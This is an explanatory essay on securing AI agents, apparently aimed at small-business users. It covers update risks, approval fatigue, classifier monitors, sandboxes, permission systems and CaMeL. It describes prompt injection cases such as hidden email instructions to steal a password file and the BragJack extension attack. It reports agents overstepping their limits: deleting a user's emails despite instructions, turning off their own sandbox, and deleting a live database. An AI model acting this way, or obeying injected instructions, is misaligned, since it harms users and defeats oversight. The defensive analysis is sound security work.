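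The study tracks internet addresses rather than machines. If somebody updates a rented server and its address changes, the study counts one departure and one arrival, so it will have missed some updates. Between 30% and 65% of the outdated addresses had vanished by the end. Even if we leave those out and take the least favourable combination of the published ranges, at most about 8% of the remaining addresses had upgraded. Many of these servers were probably running unattended, with nobody to notice a new version.

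### Making updates automatic

Users who update OpenClaw by hand have to do so often to keep up with security fixes. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) collected 602 advisories that the project published between 31 January and 15 May 2026, or nearly six a day. In the last twelve days of February, researchers filed 150 while the maintainers were still merging patches for the previous 73. The numbers partly reflect how many people were looking for flaws, and one release can fix dozens of them. But someone who updated OpenClaw once a month, which would be conscientious for most household software, would have spent much of that spring running a version with published flaws.

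Browsers had a milder version of this problem, and their makers largely solved it by no longer relying on users. Chrome, which Google launched in 2008, downloaded and installed new versions in the background. The following year, Thomas Duebendorfer and Stefan Frei compared browsers using Google's server logs. Within three weeks of a new release, 97% of active Chrome users had it. Firefox, which asked users before installing an update, reached 85%. Opera, which made users repeat the full installation, reached 24%. This wasn't a controlled experiment, since different people chose different browsers, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap between Chrome and Opera.

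Operating systems also moved toward automatic updating after damaging attacks. In August 2003, the Blaster worm spread across Windows machines through a flaw that Microsoft had patched almost a month earlier. A year later, Microsoft released a major update to Windows XP that pressed users to turn on automatic updating.

Automatic updating moves one precaution from the user to the software, so fixes arrive even if the user forgets to install them. Ruth would be safer if OpenClaw installed its own security releases automatically, but she would then be trusting the maker's release process completely. If an attacker gained control of that process, a malicious version would reach everyone as efficiently as a patch does. That risk is usually worth taking with a browser maker that has a large security team. But Chrome and Edge also update their extensions automatically, which means trusting thousands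 of separate publishers.

### When the update is the attack

In September 2026, TechSpot's *Popular Chrome extensions were quietly weaponized to steal crypto from 80,000 users* (2026) reported on 19 browser extensions that had turned malicious, which the security company Socket had traced to a single operation. The attackers had built 14 of them and bought the other five from legitimate developers. All 19 worked as advertised at first. Then, over about six months, the attackers released updates with code that stole from cryptocurrency wallets and collected other data.

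The most popular extension let users copy text from web pages that block copying. According to CyberInsider, a developer called PreppHint created it and later sold it. It had about 70,000 users on Chrome and 10,000 on Edge when the malicious code arrived. The headline figure of 80,000 victims is an upper limit because, as Rankiteo notes, not every installation received the harmful version.

Even careful vetting could have failed to protect users from these extensions. Someone who checked PreppHint's extension before the sale would have found an honest publisher and harmless code. The 14 extensions the attackers built also had harmless early versions, which gave them time to gain users and a good record. Users' browsers then installed the malware through automatic updates. A user who had somehow blocked updates would have kept the harmless version.

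Removing an extension from the store doesn't necessarily clean up the machines that already have it. Google took down the Chrome version of the copying tool, but TechSpot warned that people could remain infected until they found and removed the extensions themselves. The Edge version was still serving malware when Socket published its findings, and another update had switched it to a new control server.

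These extensions weren't made for agents, but the same thing had already happened with an MCP server. In September 2025, Koi, the company that later audited ClawHub, reported on postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email through a service called Postmark. The company behind Postmark had no involvement in the package. The first 15 versions worked as promised. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that blind-copied every message to the attacker's address, including any password resets or invoices. Recipients still got their email as usual. The attacker needed no new permission, since a program that can send email can also send a copy to another address.

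### Waiting a few days

One proposed compromise is to wait several days before installing a new release, unless it fixes something urgent. Security companies and registries examine new releases as they appear, and they may catch a malicious one during that time. Some package managers, the programs developers use to install other people's code, can now enforce the wait. In September 2025, pnpm added a setting that ignores any release younger than a chosen age, so a user who turns it on doesn't have to remember to wait.

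Waiting to update depends partly on other people installing the new version first and suffering the consequences. But scanners and researchers can inspect a package without relying on it, so some malware would be found even if every user waited. The larger weakness is that discovery can take longer than the wait. Koi reported the change to postmark-mcp about a week after the release, so a three-day delay would not have helped. On Edge, anyone whose waiting period ended before Socket's report would have received a malicious update that the store was still distributing.

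Waiting also leaves users exposed for longer when the release contains a security fix. Suppose Ruth had been using OpenClaw in January 2026 and had followed one of three rules. The table is based on a release date of 30 January for the fix to CVE-2026-25253 and on Ruth acting on the first day her rule allows.

| Ruth's rule | When she installs the fix | Days since the attack code became public |
|---|---|---|
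| Install every release immediately | 30 January | 1 |
| Wait seven days unless an official advisory says the release fixes a flaw | 3 February | 5 |
| Wait seven days for every release | 6 February | 8 |

The exception for urgent releases saves three days here, but she is still exposed for four days longer than if she had updated immediately, because the advisory came out well after the patch. She could shorten the gap by trusting the publisher's own description of what is urgent, but criminals can also write release notes that call a release urgent.

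The exception also covers nearly every update to OpenClaw itself. OpenClaw has close to six advisories a day, so Ruth should assume that almost any new version fixes a flaw that attackers can read about. If she routinely delayed updating the agent, she would give up a fairly certain benefit to avoid a malicious official release, which is possible but much less common than an ordinary flaw.

For skills and other extensions, updating immediately is usually riskier than waiting. A new version of a receipt converter is unlikely to contain an urgent fix, and its author's account is probably much easier to steal than a browser maker's. One exception is a legitimate MCP server with a flaw that strangers can exploit over the network. But Ruth would usually lose little by waiting a few weeks to update a working skill.

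OpenClaw's commands let Ruth update the program without updating her skills. She should avoid the convenient command that updates every skill at once. She has no such choice with extensions that fetch the newest package at every start, because restarting the laptop would install any new update without her knowing.

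## Approving an agent's actions as it works

Users approve an agent's actions while it works, by allowing or denying an action each time a prompt appears, whereas vetting and updating happen before it starts a task. For Ruth, approving actions is the only precaution with a real chance against instructions hidden in an ordinary email, and only if she has turned the prompts on.

Even then, approval can fail in three ways. Ruth may approve an action without reading the prompt. She may read a prompt that omits the one fact that would have worried her. Or each step may be harmless by itself, but together they do something she has forbidden.

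### Telling an agent to ask first

In early 2026, a safety researcher at Meta told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting. It started deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and it didn't stop when she told it to. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) uses the case to show that an instruction in ordinary language isn't an enforced limit.

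The researcher's instruction was text in the model's context, like her emails, and nothing forced the model to follow it. With a built-in approval prompt, the harness holds the action until the user answers, whatever the model does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. In 56, the model hadn't followed an explicit instruction. Sometimes it ignored the instruction. In 28 reports, the instruction was no longer in the context, because harnesses shorten the context when a session gets long and can drop what the user said earlier. Better models might follow more instructions, but they still couldn't follow those the harness had dropped.

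If Ruth types "check with me before you send anything", she is relying on the model to remember and follow that instruction. Turning on approval prompts in the settings is safer, but they cover only the methods the developer anticipated. In 77 of the reports, the harness restricted the agent's built-in file tools but not shell commands that did the same thing.

### How closely people look

Users of Claude Code approve almost all of its permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93%, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put it at 97%. Most requests are probably for routine commands that users should approve, so a high rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. Anthropic suspects that users approve requests out of habit, because they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a job. But users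 may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as wanting the work done differently.

A more informative test is to show people a dangerous request and see whether they refuse it. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had answered 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so the early and late figures come from different people, but the drop fits what practitioners call approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to prompts after seeing enough of them.

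Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing the prompts, and no outside group has repeated the experiment. The testers had none of their own files at risk. People working in their own accounts may well be more careful, but they would have to be several times more careful to be dependable.

People describe themselves as more attentive than that. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of using an agent to work faster.

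Prompts were even less effective in a smaller group. Before testing a new consent system on 16 people, Li, Khabra and colleagues (*Options, Not Clicks*, 2026) asked them how they handled prompts. Only three said they read the prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to make them go away.

Many users go further and stop answering prompts at all. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic study in which newcomers approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with 750 sessions behind them. These experienced users may still be watching, as Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* notes that they also interrupt the agent more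 often than newcomers do. Interrupting works if the agent is slowly heading in the wrong direction, but it's little use against a command that copies a password file in under a second.

Scrutiny may also fade over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code that agents had submitted to public projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the early half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the late half. Reviewers also left 22% fewer comments on specific lines in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

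Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, partly because reviewers made fewer comments over time. However, better code would also attract fewer comments, and the study did not directly measure whether the agents' code had improved. Reviewing finished code also differs from answering approval prompts, and even in the late half these reviewers approved far less readily than Claude Code's users do.

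The 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected show that the problem also occurs outside experiments. The researchers judged that problems with the user's review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 the prompt hadn't given enough information for a sensible decision, with some reports falling into both groups. Of the 290 reports, 158 were confirmed incidents, and the rest were demonstrated attacks or flaws that hadn't yet hurt anyone. The reports can't show how often approval fails, because people who deny a harmful request seldom report it publicly.

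### Prompts that leave out the danger

An attentive user can judge only what is on the screen, and many prompts show the command the agent wants to run but not its effects. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, a routine command that runs whatever code the file contains. An ordinary command that builds a program from its source code can also read the user's private keys if one of the packages it uses is malicious, and the prompt looks the same either way. Ruth couldn't interpret either command, and a programmer who could would still have to open the files to know what the commands would do.

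Better prompts help. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) recruited 80 volunteers and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. The volunteers made 960 decisions in total, 12 each, on six legitimate requests and six that broke the user's stated restrictions.

| What the interface showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
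|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details, such as file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original restrictions and a log of every earlier step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around what the action would do | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The best interface more than halved unsafe approvals compared with the conventional prompt. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Rearranging the facts shown in the log may have made no further difference. After adjusting for differences between tasks and people, the researchers estimated that rearranging them reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

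At these speeds, 100 decisions take about 55 minutes with the best prompt, compared with about 27 minutes with the conventional one. Volunteers also rated the work as considerably more demanding with the best prompt, and they refused a few more legitimate requests. Few people who see dozens of prompts a day would keep up this effort, though the experiment couldn't test this because each session lasted only 20 minutes.

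### Harmless steps that add up

Hossain and colleagues designed their interface for a kind of attack that Ruth could easily face. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a vendor's note cause the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name is unremarkable. Ruth could read that prompt carefully and still approve it, because the problem lies in how the agent made the file several steps earlier.

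The software can catch this only if it tracks where files come from. The researchers' monitor records what the agent does and ignores the agent's own account. When the agent writes a new file z′ from inputs z1 to zk, the monitor gives it the combined ancestry of all the inputs: L(z′) ⊇ L(z1) ∪ … ∪ L(zk), where L(z) is everything a file z may derive from. The file report.csv therefore stays linked to the raw invoice rows even if the agent copied only some of them. Before the agent sends the file, the screen displays the user's original restriction and a notice that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows.

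With the new interface, volunteers still approved 22 of 80 requests whose violation depended on earlier steps, compared with 29 of 80 with the plain log. When the violation depended on a chain of several files, they approved 7 of 30 with each. These numbers are too small for firm conclusions, but one sentence probably can't explain a long chain of events.

The volunteers also saw only correct statements. In a separate test without people, the monitor caught 107 of 120 violations. It caught 86% of violations that depended on earlier steps, but 64% when part of the record was missing. If the monitor missed a violation, Ruth would see no warning and might be more inclined to approve the action because she had come to trust the screen. The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. When it did this for one agent, forbidden actions went through in 6 of 120 runs instead of 52, and the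 agent completed 100 legitimate tasks instead of 104.

### Deciding in advance

Users who tire of prompts can make some decisions once and let the software reuse them. The crudest way is to choose "Always Allow". Li, Khabra and colleagues describe a user who chooses it when an agent asks to search the sales folder for a price list. The permission covers the search tool in any folder, so the agent can later search the user's whole home directory without asking.

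ConLeash lets users grant narrower permissions than ordinary prompts do, such as allowing searches only within the sales folder, and asks again when the agent goes beyond them. In a study run by its developers, the 16 participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with ordinary prompts. Because the ConLeash permissions were limited, choosing them more often didn't give the agent unrestricted use of a tool. The result shows that people will accept narrow permissions when the software offers them, but it doesn't show how many harmful actions they would have stopped.

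Yan tested the more ambitious idea of having people write general rules before the agent starts. The study is also the closest to Ruth's situation, because it excluded anyone who worked in the software industry. The 113 participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, travel and purchases. The tasks required eleven of these actions, and the other seven went beyond the tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or denied every action. Another decided only on the actions that a model referred to them, which included all seven excessive ones. The last group set rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

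The people who approved every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. That figure may understate how good their judgement was, because 30 of the 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which the task didn't require but many people would welcome. Excluding that action, the figure is about 68%.

The people who wrote rules blocked about 20 percentage points fewer excessive actions after adjustment, with a 95% interval from 8 to 32 points. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which left the decision for later, and they then approved two-thirds of the excessive requests they saw. They approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked every excessive action and no necessary one, 23 of 35 people chose "ask".

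The experiment doesn't explain why the rule writers approved so much. Perhaps writing rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. They also saw only the requests that their own rules referred to them, so their approval rate isn't directly comparable with that of the other groups. Still, "ask" protected people in this study only when they went on to refuse harmful requests, even though it looks like the cautious choice.

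### Letting a model answer

To reduce approval fatigue, Anthropic gave Claude Code an auto mode that removes most approval prompts. The agent can normally read files, and make edits inside the project folder, without any check. A second model, called a classifier, checks most other actions. It first runs a quick check that leans towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about any action flagged by the first check. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user gets prompts again.

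The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files it has read. The agent therefore can't use explanations to win approval, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach the classifier directly. A separate check scans incoming material for hidden instructions and warns the agent about them.

The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands from Anthropic's experiment, while the testers blocked 143 (14%). Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier for each command would have stopped 943, six more than the classifier alone.

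Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work, and because another model graded the sessions.

In an outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of the 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. But the success rate was only 0.09% when the same models ran without permission checks, so nearly all of the resistance in that test came from the models.

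Auto mode can misjudge what the user has agreed to, a mistake that a careful user might not make. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which its agent had tried to do more than the user wanted, and an early version of the classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Someone who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, for example, hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The user could have settled that in a few seconds. Anthropic says that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully, and it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

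The classifier also doesn't track the limits of what the user has permitted. Li, Khabra and colleagues replayed 50 real work sessions containing 291 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and auto mode stopped six of them. In one session, an agent with permission to work in one project deleted a folder in another. Many of the other 285 actions may have been harmless, and the researchers acknowledge that auto mode checks for dangerous actions, not crossed boundaries. They ran the test before Anthropic's latest improvements. Still, a user who thinks she has confined an agent to one folder shouldn't expect auto mode to enforce that limit.

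Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Claude Code's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026, and Anthropic announced in October that it would extend this default to most of its other apps. Like ClawHub's blocking of malicious skills, auto mode is structural security that can still make mistakes. When auto mode launched, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* advised people to keep using it in isolated environments, where a wrong decision can do less damage.

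### Making prompts worth reading

The protection that approval provides depends heavily on the conditions. If an agent attempted 100 harmful actions and each produced an approval prompt, then at the rates in these experiments, 24 would go ahead with the best interface Hossain and colleagues tested, 55 with their conventional prompt, and 86 with Anthropic's testers.

The different tasks and interfaces account for some of this gap, but the frequency of bad requests probably matters too. Half the requests were unsafe in the study by Hossain and colleagues, and 7 of 18 were excessive in Yan's, so participants had good reason to stay alert. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a long run of ordinary ones, which is much closer to everyday use. The higher success rates probably overstate how well someone like Ruth would do, since she might go months without seeing an attack.

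Sandboxing can remove many prompts by limiting what a command can reach, but seeing fewer prompts doesn't guarantee that users will make better decisions. In Yan's study, people who saw only the requests that a model referred to them answered 10 prompts instead of 18 and blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions, no more than people who saw every request. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the benefit of cutting hundreds of prompts to a handful remains untested.

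In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they look more closely at unexpected requests. Prompts are most useful for these requests, if they describe the consequence in words the user understands.

For Ruth, the actions most worth an approval prompt are sending mail to a new address, deleting records and paying money. If the fake "revised invoice" led her assistant to try to forward private messages to a stranger, a prompt that showed the messages and the address would give her a good chance of stopping it, because she knows who the firm deals with. She would be much less likely to stop it if the prompt showed only a shell command, especially if she had already clicked through 50 other prompts that day.

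## Security built into the software

A limit that the software enforces works as well on Ruth's fiftieth command of the day as on the first. But many features that vendors call security still depend on the user. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the control would still hold if the user made the mistake it is meant to guard against. If Ruth installs a malicious skill and the skill still can't open her saved passwords, the control is structural. If the control works only because she turned it on, read something or clicked the right button, it is a form of user caution.

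### Hard cases for the test

OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default. Once it is on, it stays in effect whatever Ruth does next, so the mechanism passes. OpenClaw as she receives it fails, because she can forget to turn the sandbox on, which is probably her most likely mistake. The same sandbox would be structural for an employee whose company had turned it on and locked the setting. Li and colleagues similarly point out that a claim about how well the software isolates a skill is a claim about one particular deployment.

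Other limits are on by default, but a user can remove them with one click. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) reports that the company Forever Security found ways out of the browsers inside five AI coding assistants. In three of them, a malicious project could read files elsewhere on the disk. Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports because users had already answered a prompt asking whether they trusted the project, although Anthropic accepted a report that another company filed a day later. Forever's researcher Gal Weizman replied that an assistant is unusable in an untrusted project, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". If he is right, the limit fails the test, because trusting a bad project is the mistake at issue. A click that opened one extra folder for one session would be a much smaller failure, since the rest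 of the limit would stay in place.

Sometimes the agent removes the limit. In Forever's test of Cursor, a user approved a command that a web page had hidden behind a harmless-looking button. Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, and the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again, though nothing on the page had told it to. The command only opened the calculator, the attack didn't work every time, and Cursor has since fixed the flaw. But a sandbox can't protect the user once the agent turns it off, so the setting that controls it has to be out of the agent's reach.

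A second model that reviews actions, as in Claude Code's auto mode, needs nothing from the user, so it passes the test, but it can still be wrong. Frontier Model Forum distinguishes deterministic controls, such as a rule about which folders a process may open, from probabilistic ones, such as a classifier that flags likely attacks. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) object in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that using one model to guard another is circular, because text that manipulates the agent may also manipulate its reviewer. Restricting what the reviewer sees, as auto mode does, reduces this problem but doesn't help the reviewer judge what the user would have wanted if the user never said.

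A reviewing model is built into the software but can still make mistakes, so its error rate matters most, whereas the main thing to know about a file permission is which files it covers.

### A sandbox on files and network

Suppose the email headed "revised invoice" contains an instruction for Ruth's assistant to open the file of her saved passwords and send the contents to the attacker. Suppose also that the model follows the instruction, because the other controls are needed only if it does.

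With a sandbox, the harness starts each command in a process that has fewer rights than Ruth. When the command tries to open a file outside the permitted folders, the operating system refuses. The process usually has no direct internet connection, so its traffic goes through a proxy, a small program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against a second list.

The theft normally fails at the first of these checks, because the operating system refuses to open the password file. If Ruth keeps her passwords in a spreadsheet among the invoices, the command can read them, but the proxy won't connect to the attacker's server. Anthropic added such a sandbox to Claude Code in October 2025 and argued in *Beyond permission prompts* that both restrictions are necessary. An agent with unrestricted network access can send out any file it can read, and one with unrestricted disk access may be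 able to change the files that keep it confined.

The attacker may still be able to get the data out, because a sandbox around commands doesn't cover tools that run outside it. If the assistant has a separate tool for sending mail, it can paste the spreadsheet's contents into an ordinary message. Coverage can be uneven even within one product. Wang and colleagues cite the network-isolated container in OpenAI's Codex as an example of a safe default. But according to Help Net Security, Codex's built-in browser didn't confine a local page to its project folder, and neither Codex nor Microsoft's VS Code had a fix by 29 October 2026.

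Sandboxing also gets in the way of legitimate work. A command that needs another folder or an unlisted website fails until somebody adds it to the allowed list, and Wang and colleagues call Codex's closed default both safe and obstructive. But the harness no longer has to prompt the user about commands that can do little damage. Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84% in use by its own staff. That would reduce 100 prompts to 16, a real gain given how people behave after 50, but the figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped.

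Security defaults varied among products in 2026. Codex isolated commands from the network, and Anthropic's hosted service ran skills in a sandbox. Claude Code and OpenClaw offered sandboxes that users had to turn on. Aider, another coding agent, had no sandbox when Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 products in April.

### Permissions that the software enforces

A sandbox around the whole agent has to allow everything the agent does. Ruth's assistant needs her inbox and the internet, but her receipt skill needs neither. Least privilege means giving each component only the access its task requires.

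To enforce this, the platform first needs the extension's author to declare what the extension will access, for example that the skill reads and writes one folder. The platform records that permission at installation. Whenever the skill requests access, code outside the model checks the request against the record and refuses anything not listed. The receipt skill's script therefore can't open the password file, even though the assistant itself could. The injected email fails in the same way if the component that handles mail has no permission to read other files.

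Skills have no binding declaration of what they need. Li and colleagues point out that this weakens sandboxes too, because neither the user nor an auditing program can check whether a given sandbox is restrictive enough for a skill.

MCP leaves user consent to the application that runs the agent. In their paper on ConLeash, a consent system they tested on 16 people, Li, Khabra and colleagues note that the MCP specification requires applications to get consent before using a tool but states that the protocol can't enforce this. The protocol also has no way to limit consent to certain files or to withdraw it later. Claude Code and Cursor apply fairly detailed permissions to their built-in tools, but when an MCP server provides the same function, they offer little more than "allow once" or "always allow".

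To enforce its narrower permissions, ConLeash reduces each tool call to a boundary φ = ⟨lᵢ, lₒ, τ, E⟩, where lᵢ is the input's source, lₒ is the output's destination, τ is the data's sensitivity, and E is the set of effects, such as reading or deleting. An existing permission φ′ covers the call only if φ ⊑ φ′, which means the call stays within the permission on all four counts. Permission to search the invoices folder therefore doesn't cover deleting anything in it.

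Users can also set prohibitions that no later approval overrides. Suppose Ruth forbids the assistant to send files from outside the invoices folder to anyone outside the firm. If the assistant compresses the password file and attaches the archive to an email, ConLeash applies the file's sensitivity label to the archive and blocks the message without asking Ruth to approve it.

On 984 recorded sequences of tool calls, ConLeash allowed 98.3% of the harmless calls without asking and caught 99.4% of the calls that went beyond what the user had permitted. In the real work sessions, it caught 278 of the 291 boundary crossings, while auto mode had stopped six. These are good results, but the researchers built both the system and the benchmark, and they assume that MCP servers are honest. A malicious server could receive a harmless-looking call and do something else, and stopping it would require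 a sandbox around the server.

Software that reliably enforces permissions can still allow harm if those permissions are too broad. Sixteen of the 21 products that Wang and colleagues surveyed let users set boundaries on what the agent can access. Users tend to widen these boundaries by choosing "always allow", and the software has no principled way of narrowing them. The researchers trace one accident, in which an agent from the company Replit deleted a live database in July 2025, to a configuration that gave a development task write access to live systems. Permissions that expire after each task would help, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that they are awkward for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day.

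### One extension, five assistants

For years, Chrome and Edge have enforced extension permissions by default. In September 2026, Forever Security publicised an attack called BragJack, which shows how adding an AI assistant can undo that protection. According to The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026), a single extension could take over AI features in five products: Gemini Live in Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Microsoft Edge, Opera Neon, and Claude in Chrome, which is itself an extension.

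Each of these assistants has one part on the company's servers that decides what to do and another in the browser that can see the screen and act. The part in the browser accepts commands from one trusted web page. Ordinary extensions can't command the browser, but many can change web pages, as ad blockers do. Forever's extension changed the trusted page and sent its own commands from there. It needed only two common permissions, and a cautious user who checked them would have had little reason to object.

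The browsers' permission rules worked as designed, but the assistant obeyed a page that extensions could edit. Any extension with permission to change that page could therefore also direct the assistant.

How much an attacker could steal depended on what each company let its assistant access. In Chrome and Comet, the extension could read files on the computer, so Ruth's password file would have been exposed. In Chrome, it could also turn on the camera and microphone. It couldn't read local files in Edge, Opera Neon or Claude in Chrome, but in those three and in Comet it could make the agent act for the attacker.

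Better judgement by the model wouldn't have helped much. Ankura (2026) says the extension's instructions arrived through the channel reserved for the vendor, so defences that scan untrusted content for instructions never checked them. The user had little chance to intervene either. The Hacker News describes the attack as needing one click in one place and none in another, and Ankura says it needed no further interaction once the extension was installed.

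The software did not isolate the assistant's trusted page from the extension. Google fixed its version of the flaw in January 2026, and Microsoft fixed its version in July. Ankura reports that the vendors have patched the flaws and that nobody is known to have used them in a real attack. The findings for Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome rest on Forever's own account. Claude's extension had already had a related problem. CyberScoop reported that LayerX had found a way for any other extension, even one without special permissions, to give it hidden instructions.

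Isolation also affects how much harm prompt injection does. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* describes an August 2026 demonstration by the security company Zenity in which a malicious calendar invitation took over a PC through Comet in about five seconds. The attack worked because Comet could read and write local files, a flaw that Perplexity has since fixed. Zenity's researchers couldn't get Gemini in Chrome to access local files, but they did get it to delete servers in a user's Amazon cloud account, because protecting the laptop doesn't protect accounts the user is already logged in to.

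### Separating instructions from data

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich designed CaMeL to stop injected text from choosing the agent's actions (*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025). It uses two models. The planning model receives the user's request but no untrusted content, and it writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The reading model reads the untrusted content but has no tools and can only fill in values that the program requests. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, records where every value came from and checks a policy before each tool call.

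Suppose Ruth asks the assistant to file a supplier's latest invoice and confirm that it has arrived. The planning model writes a program that finds the email, saves the attachment, extracts the invoice number and replies to the supplier. The reading model can't act on the sentence about the password file because it can't open anything, and the program has no step that opens that file. The attacker can at most corrupt what the reading model returns, such as the invoice number.

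The record of where values came from matters when the task does involve a secret. If Ruth asks the assistant to send the office alarm code to an engineer at the address in his email, the program has to read the code, and a stranger may have written the email. A policy could allow secrets to go only to addresses that Ruth typed or already had in her contacts. The interpreter would then block the message if the address came only from the email, however convincing the email was.

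The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in settings such as banking, travel and office email. It completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in force, while an undefended agent completed 84%. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens, the units of text that determine what a model costs to run.

Tasks are hardest for CaMeL when the plan depends on untrusted content. If Ruth says "do what the accountant asks in her last email", the planning model can't plan the task because it can't read the email. Letting it read the email would let it complete the task but would also bring back the vulnerability.

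The Frontier Model Forum calls CaMeL's guarantees deterministic, which seems fair for the choice of actions. But the guarantees don't make the content true, so a dishonest sender can still get a false figure into a summary that Ruth relies on. Somebody also has to write the policies, and if the software asks the user whenever a policy blocks something, approval fatigue returns.

Skills are harder to secure with this design because they are instructions written by strangers. If the planning model trusts a skill's text, a malicious skill can control the plan. But if the system treats the text only as data, the skill can't do its job of telling the agent how to do something.

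None of the 21 products that Wang and colleagues examined let users label which data to trust. The researchers think this is partly because labeling doesn't match how people think about their data. That mismatch is less of an obstacle to adopting CaMeL, which can track where data came from without asking users to label it. CaMeL's extra cost and the tasks it prevents agents from completing are probably bigger obstacles.

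### Withholding one of three abilities

In June 2025, the programmer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside. He argued that an attacker needs all three to steal data through injected instructions, so an agent that lacks any one of them is safe from this kind of theft even if the model follows every injected instruction.

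Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes how the risk grows as the abilities combine. Injection alone can put false information into a chat. If the agent can also send data out, the attacker can collect the chat history. If the agent also has tools that fetch the user's private data, the attacker can steal that data too.

Meta turned the idea into a design rule in *Agents Rule of Two* (October 2025). In any one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three shouldn't run without supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because an agent can do serious harm without sending any data out, for example by deleting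 or buying something.

Ruth's assistant could follow the rule in several ways, each of which takes something away:

| What the session lacks | What Ruth could still use it for | What happens to the password theft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside communication | Reading all mail and drafting replies for her to send | The assistant may read the file but can't send it |
| Private data | Answering general enquiries from strangers | The assistant can't open the file |
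| Untrusted content | Sending reminders based on the firm's own ledger | The assistant never sees the malicious email |

She would lose what she probably wanted most, an assistant that reads a customer's message, looks up the account and replies. The Frontier Model Forum suggests milder restrictions, such as processing mail only from trusted senders or sending it only to approved recipients. Some developers also stop agents from automatically opening web addresses that aren't already publicly indexed, because an attacker can hide stolen data in an address created to carry it. These measures keep the assistant more useful but leave gaps. For example, an attacker may control a trusted sender's account.

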